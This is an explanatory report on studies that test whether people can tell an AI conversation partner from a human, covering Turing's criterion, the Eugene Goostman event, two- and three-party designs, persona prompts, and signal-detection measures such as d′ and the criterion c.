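# Measuring whether people can tell an AI conversation partner from a human

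## What a detection study is and what its figures count

A detection study measures whether people can tell an AI from a human by conversation alone. A judge exchanges messages, usually typed, with a partner who may be a person or a program, and then decides which it was. Researchers repeat this with many judges and count the answers. Such a study is usually called a Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed the idea in 1950. Many papers use "interrogator" for the judge and "witness" for the partner.

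Published results differ widely. Better models account for some of the spread, and much of the rest comes from how researchers arrange the conversation and which answers they count. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), 36 of 37 judges correctly told OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo from a real person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used a similar game with the later model GPT-4.5, and judges chose the AI as the human in 73% of games, so they were right in only 27%. *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, also reports a figure of 73%, but there it is the share of correct answers.

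### Turing's criterion and Turing's prediction

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for a man, a woman and a judge. The judge can't see the other two players and puts written questions to both. The man tries to make the judge misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the judge. At the end, the judge has to say which is the man and which is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

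Turing's criterion compares two error rates, one from the game with the machine and one from the game between people, and sets no fixed percentage. Temtsin and colleagues ran both games. Their judges told man from woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not statistically different from chance. A machine that did as well as those men would therefore leave judges right about half the time, so in practice Turing's criterion is close to the usual modern standard, that judges should do no better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo deceived one judge in 37, far short of both standards.

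Later in his paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This forecast for about 2000 describes a much easier test for a machine to pass, since a judge who is right 70% of the time is clearly doing better than chance. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), thinks one could argue that a simple program of the 1960s had already fulfilled the prediction.

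However, subtracting the forecast's 70% from 100% gives a pass mark, under which a program passes if it fools judges more than 30% of the time. The organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014 used that rule. In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed by convincing 33% of 30 judges that it was human.

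The 33% stands for ten judges. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, who had organised the event, later published those ten conversations with the verdicts, and the verdicts are weaker than the announcement. Each judge had talked to Goostman and a real person side by side, knowing that one of the two was a machine. But the judges marked each partner separately, as human, machine or unsure. Six of the ten called Goostman human and four were unsure. Of the six, four called the real person human as well. That leaves two judges out of thirty who got the pair the wrong way round, which is the only mistake Turing's rules allow. The same thirty games support at least four different percentages:

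| What counts as a failure by the judge | Judges out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Goostman human and the real person a machine | 2 | 7% |
| Calling Goostman human | 6 | 20% |
| Not calling Goostman a machine | 10 | 33% |
| Any error or doubt about either partner | 13 | 43% |

Warwick and Shah considered both the 33% and the 43% and preferred the 33% because it was stricter. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, objects that judges who may call both partners human are giving two separate verdicts rather than playing Turing's game. Interpreting those verdicts requires knowing how often the judges recognised the real people as human, a rate that Warwick and Shah left out. Giunti is fairly favourable to the 30% figure. Where the judge must choose between the two partners, a machine that fools 30% of judges has come 60% of the way to the 50% at which it would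 equal a person. It seems reasonable to use the number to measure that distance, but using it as a pass mark would pass a program that judges detect 70% of the time.

### Three ways to set up the test

In a two-party test the judge talks to one partner and answers "human" or "AI". Turing outlined a version of this in a 1952 radio broadcast, with a jury in place of the single judge. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) is a modern example. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played once. About a hundred served as human partners, with instructions to persuade the judge that they were human, and the rest were judges. The judges read beforehand that their partner would be either a human or an AI. They sent the first message, exchanged short typed messages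 for up to five minutes, and then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The partner was a person in about a quarter of the games and one of three programs in the rest. The programs' replies arrived after a delay that imitated reading and typing, so that judges could not identify them by their speed.

A detection study reports a pass rate for each kind of partner, which is the share of conversations with that kind of partner in which the judge answered "human". GPT-4's pass rate, for example, was 54%, while the real people's was 67%. Giunti shows formally that the two rates can vary independently under this design, because the verdict on a machine in one game does not constrain the verdict on a person in another. An AI's pass rate therefore means little without the pass rate of a human comparator, the real person the researchers compare it with.

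Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all verdicts that were right, including both people judged to be people and AIs judged to be AIs. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, cite the results of *Human or Not?*, an online two-party game with more than 1.5 million players. The players were right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of the games against a bot, and either figure could honestly be reported as the headline result.

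A three-party test brings back Turing's forced choice. In the 2026 experiment by Jones and Bergen, the judge had two chat windows open side by side and knew that one partner was a person and the other an AI. Each partner's task was to convince the judge that it was the human. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which one was. The 284 participants were students at the University of California San Diego and Prolific workers. Each played four rounds as judge and four as human partner, so the judges and the human partners came from the same pool.

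Here the figure is a win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human. The judge cannot call both partners human, so accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, and a win rate of 30% is the same result as an accuracy of 70%. Guessing produces 50% for both. Jones and Bergen expect this design to be harder on the AI than a two-party test, because the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one partner is human.

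In some studies, the judge only reads a conversation that someone else has held. For *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues took 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test, half with human partners and half with AIs. They gave 50 each to 109 students, who judged whether each partner was human or AI. The readers could not ask questions, and the partners had been trying to convince someone else. Readers were right 48.6% of the time, while the judges who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. Rathi and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to reading, since the live judges were recruited through social media and the readers were psychology students. Researchers can report accuracy or pass rates from this design, and they can reuse the transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, is a fixed test in which AI models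 judge 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiment.

### ELIZA and the persona prompt

Researchers need to rule out the possibility that a result near 50% came from judges who were not paying attention or would have believed anything. Many studies therefore include ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In Shieber's description, it imitates a psychotherapist by repeating the user's own question with the pronouns adjusted and occasionally adding a stock phrase. An attentive judge should identify it as a machine, and most judges do. ELIZA had a pass rate of 22% in the two-party test of 2024 and a win rate of 23% in the five-minute three-party games, and the students reading transcripts identified it 85% of the time.

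Researchers include a simple chatbot such as ELIZA as a manipulation check. If the same judges in the same set-up reliably identify ELIZA as a machine but fail to identify GPT-4, inattention alone does not explain the failure. ELIZA is an easy test, and Jones and Bergen concede that a critic could always ask for a more demanding one. The judges who mistook ELIZA for a human were not always credulous, since some chose it because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

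A stranger result from the three-party games is that GPT-4o, a far more capable program than ELIZA, did no better, winning 21% of its games. Its prompt, the instructions a large language model receives before the conversation begins, was probably a large part of the reason. GPT-4o received a plain prompt, which said that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and included some facts about the game and recent news. A persona prompt adds a human character and a style to imitate, in this case a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen did not try the persona prompt on GPT-4o, but they tried both prompts on LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, which won 38% of its games with the plain prompt and 56% with the persona. Since the model was the same in both conditions, the added instructions are the natural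 explanation for the difference.

Researchers select these prompts for how well they work. For the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen adapted the most successful of the many prompts they had tried in an earlier study. They told the model to type mostly in lower case, be bad at maths, swear occasionally and keep most messages very short. A pass rate therefore applies to a model together with a prompt tuned to help it pass, and the same model may do far worse with other instructions.

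The near-perfect detection of GPT-4-Turbo may partly reflect how the model was prompted. Temtsin and colleagues told it to play a student at their university, but also to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, and seldom to ask a question back. They suggest that AIs may have done well in other studies because those studies limited conversation time, while their own games had no time limit. Their data give that explanation little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. The model and the prompt also differed from those in the studies where AIs did well, and comparing the studies cannot separate the effects of model, prompt and time limit.

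Anyone who meets a detection figure needs to know how the researchers settled these points:

- The question asked. Judges may have to say whether one partner is human, which of two is human, or which of two is the AI. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), judges read a pair of written answers and looked for the human's or the AI's, depending on the task they had.
- The mix of partners: about one human in four conversations in the 2024 two-party test, always one in two in a three-party test.
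- The warning. The judges in all the experiments above were forewarned, meaning that they knew beforehand that a partner might be an AI.
- The length, from two minutes in *Human or Not?* to an average of about 14 minutes in the machine games of Temtsin and colleagues.
- The judges. LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona prompt won 45% of its five-minute games when students judged and 65% when Prolific workers did.
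- The human comparator, and what that person had to do. Jones and Bergen asked people to convince the judge; the hidden humans at the Royal Society had only to be themselves.
- The instructions to the AI, including how many prompts the researchers tried before they settled on one.

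## Ability to tell partners apart and leaning towards one answer

A judge may answer "human" to an AI because the AI came across much as people do, or because the judge says "human" to nearly everyone. A pass rate doesn't separate these two cases, so researchers who want to separate them use signal detection theory. The theory grew out of 1950s engineering work on noisy communication channels. Psychologists adopted it for experiments in which a listener says whether a faint tone was present, and others have since applied it to radiologists, juries and airport baggage screeners, who must also give yes-or-no answers on uncertain evidence.

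### A scale and a cut-off

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy introduces the idea with the example of a walk on a foggy night. A sound like footsteps and a vague outline suggest that someone is approaching. The walker combines these hints into a single strength of evidence, which is higher on average when someone is there but varies from one occasion to the next.

Similarly, a judge in a detection study forms an impression of how human each partner seemed, and these impressions can be placed along a line from least to most human. Human partners vary, since some chat easily and others come across as stiff or odd, and the impressions they leave form a bell curve around an average. Impressions of AI partners form another bell curve, usually with a lower average. The two curves overlap, and an impression in the overlap could have come from either kind of partner.

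The theory assumes that the judge picks a cut-off on this line and answers "human" whenever the impression lies above it. Four outcomes are possible:

| Partner | Judge answers "human" | Judge answers "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Hit | Miss |
| AI | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real people judged human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of AIs judged human. A judge who lowers the cut-off for answering "human" will recognise more real people but also accept more AIs. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves for people and AIs overlap less.

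Landy says a judge's cut-off should depend on how common the judge expects each kind of partner to be and how bad each mistake would be. Someone who especially wants to avoid mistaking a chatbot for a person should require strong evidence before answering "human", but will then mistake more real people for chatbots. Neither factor changes how well the judge can tell the partners apart.

### The two measures

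Both measures use a function called z, which turns a percentage into a distance. On a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. (In Excel the function is NORMSINV.)

Suppose a judge calls 84% of real people human. Then 84% of the human curve lies above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off one standard deviation below the human average. If the same judge calls 50% of AIs human, the cut-off sits exactly on the AI average. The two averages must then be one standard deviation apart. That distance is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

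d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the partners apart. If the cut-off is in the best place and there are equal numbers of humans and AIs, a judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 is right 84%. A negative d′ means the AIs were called human more often than the humans were, which can happen by chance in a small sample.

The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off. It is the distance from the neutral point, halfway between the two averages, where the curves cross and neither answer is favoured:

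c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the judge in the example, c is −½ (1 + 0), or −0.5. The cut-off lies half a standard deviation on the lenient side, so this judge leans towards "human". A judge with a positive c leans towards "AI".

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, state that d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. They consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful in many tasks. It may be doubtful here too, because a study's human partners may be a hundred different people while its AI partner is one model with one persona prompt, and the people may well vary more. If the spreads differ, d′ will change somewhat when judges become stricter or more lenient, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can't check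 whether the spreads are equal if judges give only a "human" or "AI" verdict.

### The 2024 test of GPT-4

In the two-party test that Jones and Bergen published in 2024, judges were randomly paired with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, with 100 or 101 games for each kind of partner. Judges answered "human" in 67% of games with a person, 54% with GPT-4, 50% with GPT-3.5 and 22% with ELIZA.

The paper's title claims that people cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human. This claim is based on a comparison of GPT-4's 54% pass rate with 50%, which showed no statistically significant difference. But Jones and Bergen also compared GPT-4 with the real people, who passed significantly more often (p = 0.017). If judges treated the two kinds of partner alike, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time. This suggests that judges can distinguish GPT-4 from real people to some extent.

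The extent follows from the formulas. The values below are new calculations from the rounded pass rates, not figures that Jones and Bergen report. z(67%) is 0.44 and z(54%) is 0.10, so:

- d′ = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34
- c = −½ (0.44 + 0.10) = −0.27
- balanced accuracy, the average of the share of humans judged correctly (67%) and the share of GPT-4 partners judged correctly (46%), = 56.5%

This result reflects a weak ability to tell the partners apart and a moderate leaning towards answering "human". A fair title would have been "People can barely distinguish GPT-4 from a human".

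A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of d′. The pass rates imply about 68 "human" verdicts in 101 games with people and 54 in 100 with GPT-4. Simply comparing those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is weaker evidence of a difference than the published 0.017, and a 95% confidence interval for d′ from roughly 0 to 0.7. An earlier and larger public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), provides better evidence that the gap is real. It tried many prompts on visitors to a website. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66% of 793 games for real people. Those rates give a d′ of 0.42, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.54. That interval is a little too narrow because some visitors played several times.

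On a scale where the average real person in the 2024 test is at zero, the judges' cut-off is at −0.44, and the averages are −0.34 for GPT-4, −0.44 for GPT-3.5 and −1.21 for ELIZA. Judges didn't know which kind of partner they had, so they couldn't have used a different cut-off for each. An AI whose average falls on the cut-off has a pass rate of exactly 50%. GPT-3.5's average does, yet it is still clearly below that of real people. Comparing an AI's pass rate with 50% therefore measures how far the AI is from the judges' cut-off, not how far it is from real people.

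The cut-off can vary a great deal. The next table keeps d′ at 0.34 and moves only the criterion:

| c | "Human" to humans | "Human" to the AI | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 37% | 25% | 56% |
| 0 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| −0.27 (the 2024 judges) | 67% | 54% | 56.5% |
| −1 | 88% | 80% | 54% |
| −1.5 | 95% | 91% | 52% |

The same AI, facing judges of the same ability, could therefore have a pass rate of 25% or 91%, depending on how the judges lean. Balanced accuracy varies much less, although it also falls towards 50% when the leaning becomes extreme.

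### Which pass rate counts as passing

Jones and Bergen chose a 50% threshold because at that level judges are no better than chance at identifying the machine. They considered the 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast arbitrary. They also thought 50% suited the practical question of whether people online can reliably recognise other humans. They knew that random guessing would also produce 50%, but pointed to two signs that their judges hadn't guessed. The judges identified ELIZA as a machine, and those who took GPT-4 for a human were on average 73% confident.

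These signs make blind guessing unlikely, but they don't justify a 50% pass mark, because 50% is the chance level for a single kind of partner only if the judges don't lean towards either answer. Judges who can't tell partners apart but say "human" 80% of the time will pass 80% of AIs and 80% of people. If they say it 30% of the time, an AI that imitates people perfectly will get a pass rate of 30% and fail.

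Assessing whether people can reliably recognise other humans also requires the human pass rate, since they must accept humans more often than they accept machines. The 54% alone does show how often this AI passed as human with these judges, because a person who takes a chatbot for a human has been fooled, whether through lack of skill or through a readiness to answer "human".

Giunti proposes a criterion for both two-party and three-party tests: a machine passes if it is at least as likely to be taken for a human as a real person is. In a three-party test, the threshold is 50%, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. In a two-party test, the probabilities are independent. In Giunti's example, judges take a machine for human half the time but recognise real people 75% of the time, so the machine would have to reach 75% to pass. By the same rule, GPT-4 had to reach 67% in the 2024 test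 and fell short.

Giunti's criterion agrees with signal detection theory, because equal pass rates mean equal z values and so a d′ of 0, whatever the judges' leaning. His measure for machines that fall short does not agree with the theory. It is the machine's pass rate divided by the human one, which is 50/75, or two thirds, in his example and would be 54/67, or 0.81, for GPT-4. This ratio changes with the judges' leaning. In the table above, it is 0.68 for the strictest judges and 0.91 for those with a c of −1, but d′ is the same in both rows, which makes d′ the better measure of distance from human performance.

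In 2023, Jones and Bergen called the human pass rate the "more stringent" test, but worried that it might be unfair to the AI, which has to deceive while a person only has to be honest. That would matter in a comparison of intelligence, but when the aim is to find out whether judges can tell the partners apart, the AI's harder task is part of what the study is about. A more serious problem is that the human partners may perform badly. In the 2023 public test, some people pretended to be an AI for fun. This lowers the human pass rate and makes it easier for an AI to match.

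The choice of passing line affects how authors describe the result. Jones, Bergen and two colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 version that an AI has passed "on some interpretations", words that were not in the 2024 abstract. The new version also repeats the test with students, who called GPT-4o human in 77% of games and real people in 71%, so the AI passes by either line in that test.

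### Judges with a fixed answer

AI judges show the most extreme leaning on record in this field. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* describes a pilot study using an invented dating app. Two sides exchange three questions and answers each, and then each side decides whether the other was a human or an AI. A moderator relays the messages so that response speed doesn't reveal which it was. By July 2026 the AI systems had judged 18 human partners and 18 AI partners and answered "human" all 36 times, so they misjudged only the AIs. One gave the "Britishness" of another AI's replies as its reason for judging that partner human.

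These systems were right in every game with a human and wrong in every game with an AI, so looking at only one kind of game would give a misleading picture of their ability. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, so they showed no ability to discriminate. The formulas can't be applied directly to these rates because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to each number of trials. Both rates then become 18.5 out of 19, or 97%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.94. The 36 verdicts came from only two models, each with three levels of prompting, so they show how strong a leaning can be but little about AI judges in general.

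The people in the pilot identified their AI partner in 17 of 18 conversations. A judge who called every partner an AI would have scored 18 out of 18 with no skill, so measuring their ability to tell partners apart also requires a hit rate, the share of human partners they recognise as human. The pilot had no hit rate because Lancaster University had not yet completed the conversations between two humans. If the same people would recognise 90% of humans, their d′ is about 2.9. If they would recognise only 20%, it is about 0.75.

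AI models can also lean heavily towards one answer when they have some ability to tell the two categories apart. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and models sorted photographs of faces from generated ones. The people were almost unbiased, correctly identifying 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the generated ones. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 96.2% of the generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 64%. Those two rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.3. An unbiased judge with that d′ would have been right 74% of the time, so the model's leaning towards "generated" lowered its accuracy by ten points.

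The distinction also matters for training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course in which analysts saw 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. The analysts became better at telling the images apart, with d′ rising by 0.36, while the shift in c was small and not statistically significant. Their score on generated images alone could not have shown this, because the uneven mix might have made them more inclined to answer "AI", which would raise that score without any gain in skill.

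### Comparing conversation studies

The same calculation works for any two-party study that reports both pass rates. The figures for *Human or Not?*, an online game with two-minute chats, are the ones Jones and Bergen cite. All d′ and c values in the table were calculated for this report.

| Study and AI partner | "Human" to humans | "Human" to the AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, various models | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
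| Public test of 2023, GPT-4 with its best prompt | 66% | 49.7% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| Test of 2024, GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| Test of 2024, GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Test of 2024, ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | +0.17 |
| Repeat with students, GPT-4o | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | −0.65 |

Real people pass between 66% and 73% of the time throughout, so judges wrongly reject around three in ten of them. As long as that holds, an AI that passes 50% of the time is still some way short of a human. The value of c depends on which two partners are being compared. It is positive for ELIZA because ELIZA's average is so low that the neutral point between that average and the human one falls below the same cut-off, not because ELIZA's judges were stricter.

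In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into online groups of three to work on a task, without telling them that some teammates were AIs. Afterwards each person classified both teammates as human, AI or "not sure". Yan and colleagues found a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257) and what they call a slight tendency towards "human".

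The word "slight" is questionable because it is based on a different measure of leaning, β, which is the height of one curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the other. When the two curves nearly coincide, their heights are nearly equal everywhere, so β is close to 1 wherever the judge puts the cut-off. Here β was 1.065. But these participants answered "AI" for only 32% of the AIs and 28% of the humans, which corresponds to a c of −0.54, twice the leaning of the 2024 judges.

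Part of that leaning arises because Yan and colleagues counted "not sure" answers, which made up 16% of the total, as "human". Leaving them out gives a c of −0.37, and counting them as "AI" gives −0.10. The estimate of d′ stays between 0.09 and 0.12, so the finding of very low sensitivity doesn't depend on how these answers are handled.

The sign of c means different things in different papers, so readers need to check it before comparing values. Yan and colleagues, like the two image studies, treat the AI as the signal to detect, so a hit is an AI correctly called AI and a positive c means a leaning towards "human". Landy measures c from the average of the lower curve instead of the neutral point. In *Beyond pass or fail*, where judges chose between two answers, c measures a leaning towards the answer that came first or the one that came second.

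### What confidence ratings add

Confidence ratings show how judges would have performed at cut-offs other than the one they used, which a single pair of pass rates can't show. In the 2024 test, judges rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100 after each verdict. An analyst can put a minus sign on the ratings for "AI" verdicts to get one scale from −100 (certainly an AI) to +100 (certainly a human). Counting only ratings above +50 as "human" gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate of a strict judge, and counting all ratings above −50 gives those of a lenient one. Landy describes the same procedure with five levels of confidence, which provide four cut-offs.

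Plotting these pairs with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Judges who can't tell the partners apart produce a straight diagonal, because their hit and false alarm rates rise equally. The better the judges, the more the curve bends towards the upper left corner. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for perfect discrimination, and equals the share of correct choices expected if the judge saw one human and one AI together. It summarises performance at all cut-offs, so it doesn't depend on the one the judges used.

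*Represented but misread* (2026), in which language models sort human texts from AI texts, derives its d′ from this area. It also tests the theory by pushing the models towards one answer, either by swapping the order of the two options or by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI. If the theory describes the models correctly, this should change c but not d′.

The curve can also be used to check the assumption of equal spread. Converting both rates to z values turns the curve into a straight line, whose slope is the standard deviation of the AI impressions divided by that of the human ones. A slope of 1 supports the simple formula for d′. A slope below 1 would mean the human impressions vary more than the AI ones.

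One result from the 2024 test suggests that the bell-curve model assumed above doesn't fit perfectly. Under that model, impressions far from the cut-off should produce the most confident verdicts and the most accurate ones. With ELIZA, more confident judges were indeed more often right, but with real people, more confident verdicts were more often wrong. Perhaps some of the human partners seemed thoroughly artificial. The judges who gave the highest confidence ratings may also have been those who most trusted their ability to spot machines.

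Graded answers can also reveal differences that verdicts don't show. In Yan and colleagues' study, participants rated each teammate's humanness from 1 to 7, averaging 5.40 for humans and 5.10 for AIs. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), whereas the confidence interval for d′ from the same participants' verdicts just includes zero. A participant who rates two teammates 5 and 6 may call both "human", which loses the difference between them.

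### Why pooled verdicts understate ability

Each judge in the 2024 test gave one verdict, so the d′ of 0.34 was calculated as if about two hundred people were one judge with one cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against combining people in this way unless their leanings and abilities are similar. Differences in cut-off can lower the combined d′. For example, two judges might both have a d′ of 1, but one is strict and the other lenient. The strict judge, with a c of +1, calls 31% of humans and 7% of AIs human. The lenient judge, with a c of −1, calls 93% of humans and 69% of AIs human. Together they call 62% of humans and 38% of AIs human, which gives a d′ of only 0.62.

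If judges' cut-offs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, on the same scale as d′, the pooled d′ is the individual d′ divided by √(1 + s²). If the 2024 judges' cut-offs varied as much as their partners did, s would be 1, and a pooled d′ of 0.34 would correspond to an individual d′ of 0.48. One verdict per judge isn't enough to estimate s. But if partners are assigned at random, pooling doesn't create sensitivity where there is none, because judges who can't tell humans from AIs accept both equally often on average, however much their cut-offs differ.

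The alternative is to calculate d′ separately for each judge, which requires many verdicts from each. Yan and colleagues did this with only two verdicts per person. They found that the individual values averaged −0.012 and clustered around zero, and concluded that the sample contained no minority of skilled detectors. Two verdicts per person are too few to support that conclusion, because someone who correctly identifies one human and one AI may be an expert or may have been lucky, and a good judge will quite often get one wrong.

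## What it means when the AI is chosen over the real person

When judges see a person and an AI side by side and have to pick the human, it matters far less where they put their cut-off and how much it varies between them. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) explain in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* that people who make such a forced choice get both items right or both wrong, so they can't use one category more often than the other. This requires them to know that they always get one of each, as the judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party games did. Those judges knew that half of their partners were human, so their errors couldn't come from assuming that nearly all of them were bots.

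Some papers also call a two-party test a forced choice, because the judge must give one of two answers. Düvel and Kopiez consider that label incorrect, since a judge who sees one partner at a time can say "human" every time.

### From sensitivity to accuracy

Signal detection theory needs no cut-off for the three-party test. The judge picks whichever partner seems more human, and is right whenever the impression of the person minus the impression of the AI is above zero. This difference follows a bell curve, like the impressions themselves. Its average is d′ and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up (1 + 1 = 2). The share of that curve above zero is the judge's accuracy:

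accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ reverses z, turning a distance back into a percentage. A d′ of 0 gives 50%, and a d′ of 1 gives 76%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* also reports the 76% figure for experiments in which people say which of two intervals contained a signal. The formula for calculating d′ from an observed accuracy is d′ = √2 × z(accuracy).

In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, the d′ between GPT-4 and the real people was 0.34. Dividing by √2 gives 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is 59.5%. So the judges should pick the real person about 60% of the time if they see both, although the paper's title says people "cannot distinguish" GPT-4 from a human. This prediction is rough because the confidence interval for d′ ran from about 0 to 0.7, which corresponds to an accuracy between 50% and 69%. If the judges' cut-offs varied as much as their partners did,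 their individual d′ was nearer 0.48 and the prediction rises to 63%.

Both kinds of test included ELIZA, so its results can be used to check the conversion. Its two-party d′ of 1.21 predicts 80% accuracy in a three-party test, and the judges in the five-minute three-party games reached 77%. The two tests used different judges and human comparators, and some of the agreement may be luck.

Forced choice can also reveal an ability that yes-or-no answers miss. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, had people compare the arms of a cross on a screen while a red line appeared unexpectedly to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. Nartker and colleagues then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% answered correctly, a d′ of about 0.5.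 Apparently some of them had seen something of the line, but not enough to say "yes".

### The biases that remain

A judge can still favour one side of the screen. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 gives the partner in the left window a bonus of one standard deviation. This judge will be right 92% of the time when the human is on the left and 50% of the time when the human is on the right, for an average of 71%, compared with 76% without the bonus. If the human appears on each side equally often, favouring a side lowers accuracy towards 50% but not below it. If the human is more often on the left, a judge who favours the left will score above 50% even without any skill.

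Order can also bias the results when the judge meets the partners one after the other. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that studies have found several kinds of bias even in forced-choice experiments, where people typically compare two sounds or images in succession. Jones and Bergen's judges had both conversations open at once, which should reduce such effects. Researchers can check for side and order biases by reporting accuracy separately for each side and each order.

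A three-party test is better for measuring whether people can tell an AI from a person, but it is less realistic than a two-party test. Düvel and Kopiez give the example of a listener who wonders whether a guitar was recorded through a real amplifier or a digital simulation. The listener hears one recording and has no second version to compare it with. Similarly, people who meet a stranger online usually can't compare the stranger with someone they know is human.

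### The two five-minute studies

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute games with 126 psychology students (average age 21), then repeated the study with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). After exclusions, they had 1,023 games. The median conversation contained 8 messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so participants typically decided after reading about four replies from each partner, none longer than 300 characters.

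Each judge was to meet four AIs in four rounds: GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of these two models with the plain prompt, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. Judges didn't learn after a round whether they had been right. These are the AIs' win rates, with values of d′ calculated here from the combined figures:

| AI and prompt | Students | Prolific workers | Both | d′ |
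|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. With the plain prompt, judges were somewhat better at telling GPT-4.5 from a person than judges in 2024 were at telling GPT-4 from one. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models can't easily work out what will seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take".

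Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. This prompt did best, as did the models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones says the main difficulty was getting the model "to not do stuff that ChatGPT does", such as always writing in complete sentences. Spelling mistakes were hard to get right. A model told to make them would put one in every word, and they didn't look like the result of hitting the wrong key.

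The 73% came from new games, so choosing the best prompt in advance doesn't make it a fluke. But nobody ran a similar preliminary round to select the most convincing humans.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the first release of these results. Citing the researcher Toby Ord, he writes that the paper is not entirely convincing if one reads the fine print. He himself objects that fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is a low bar compared with fooling a trained judge for hours, and that the models depended on tricks. He also says that ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA" without the right prompt. That overstates a difference of two percentage points between GPT-4o and ELIZA, which never played each other. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt did better than ELIZA. The difference wasn't statistically significant in either group of judges,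 but it would be if the groups were combined (p of about 0.03).

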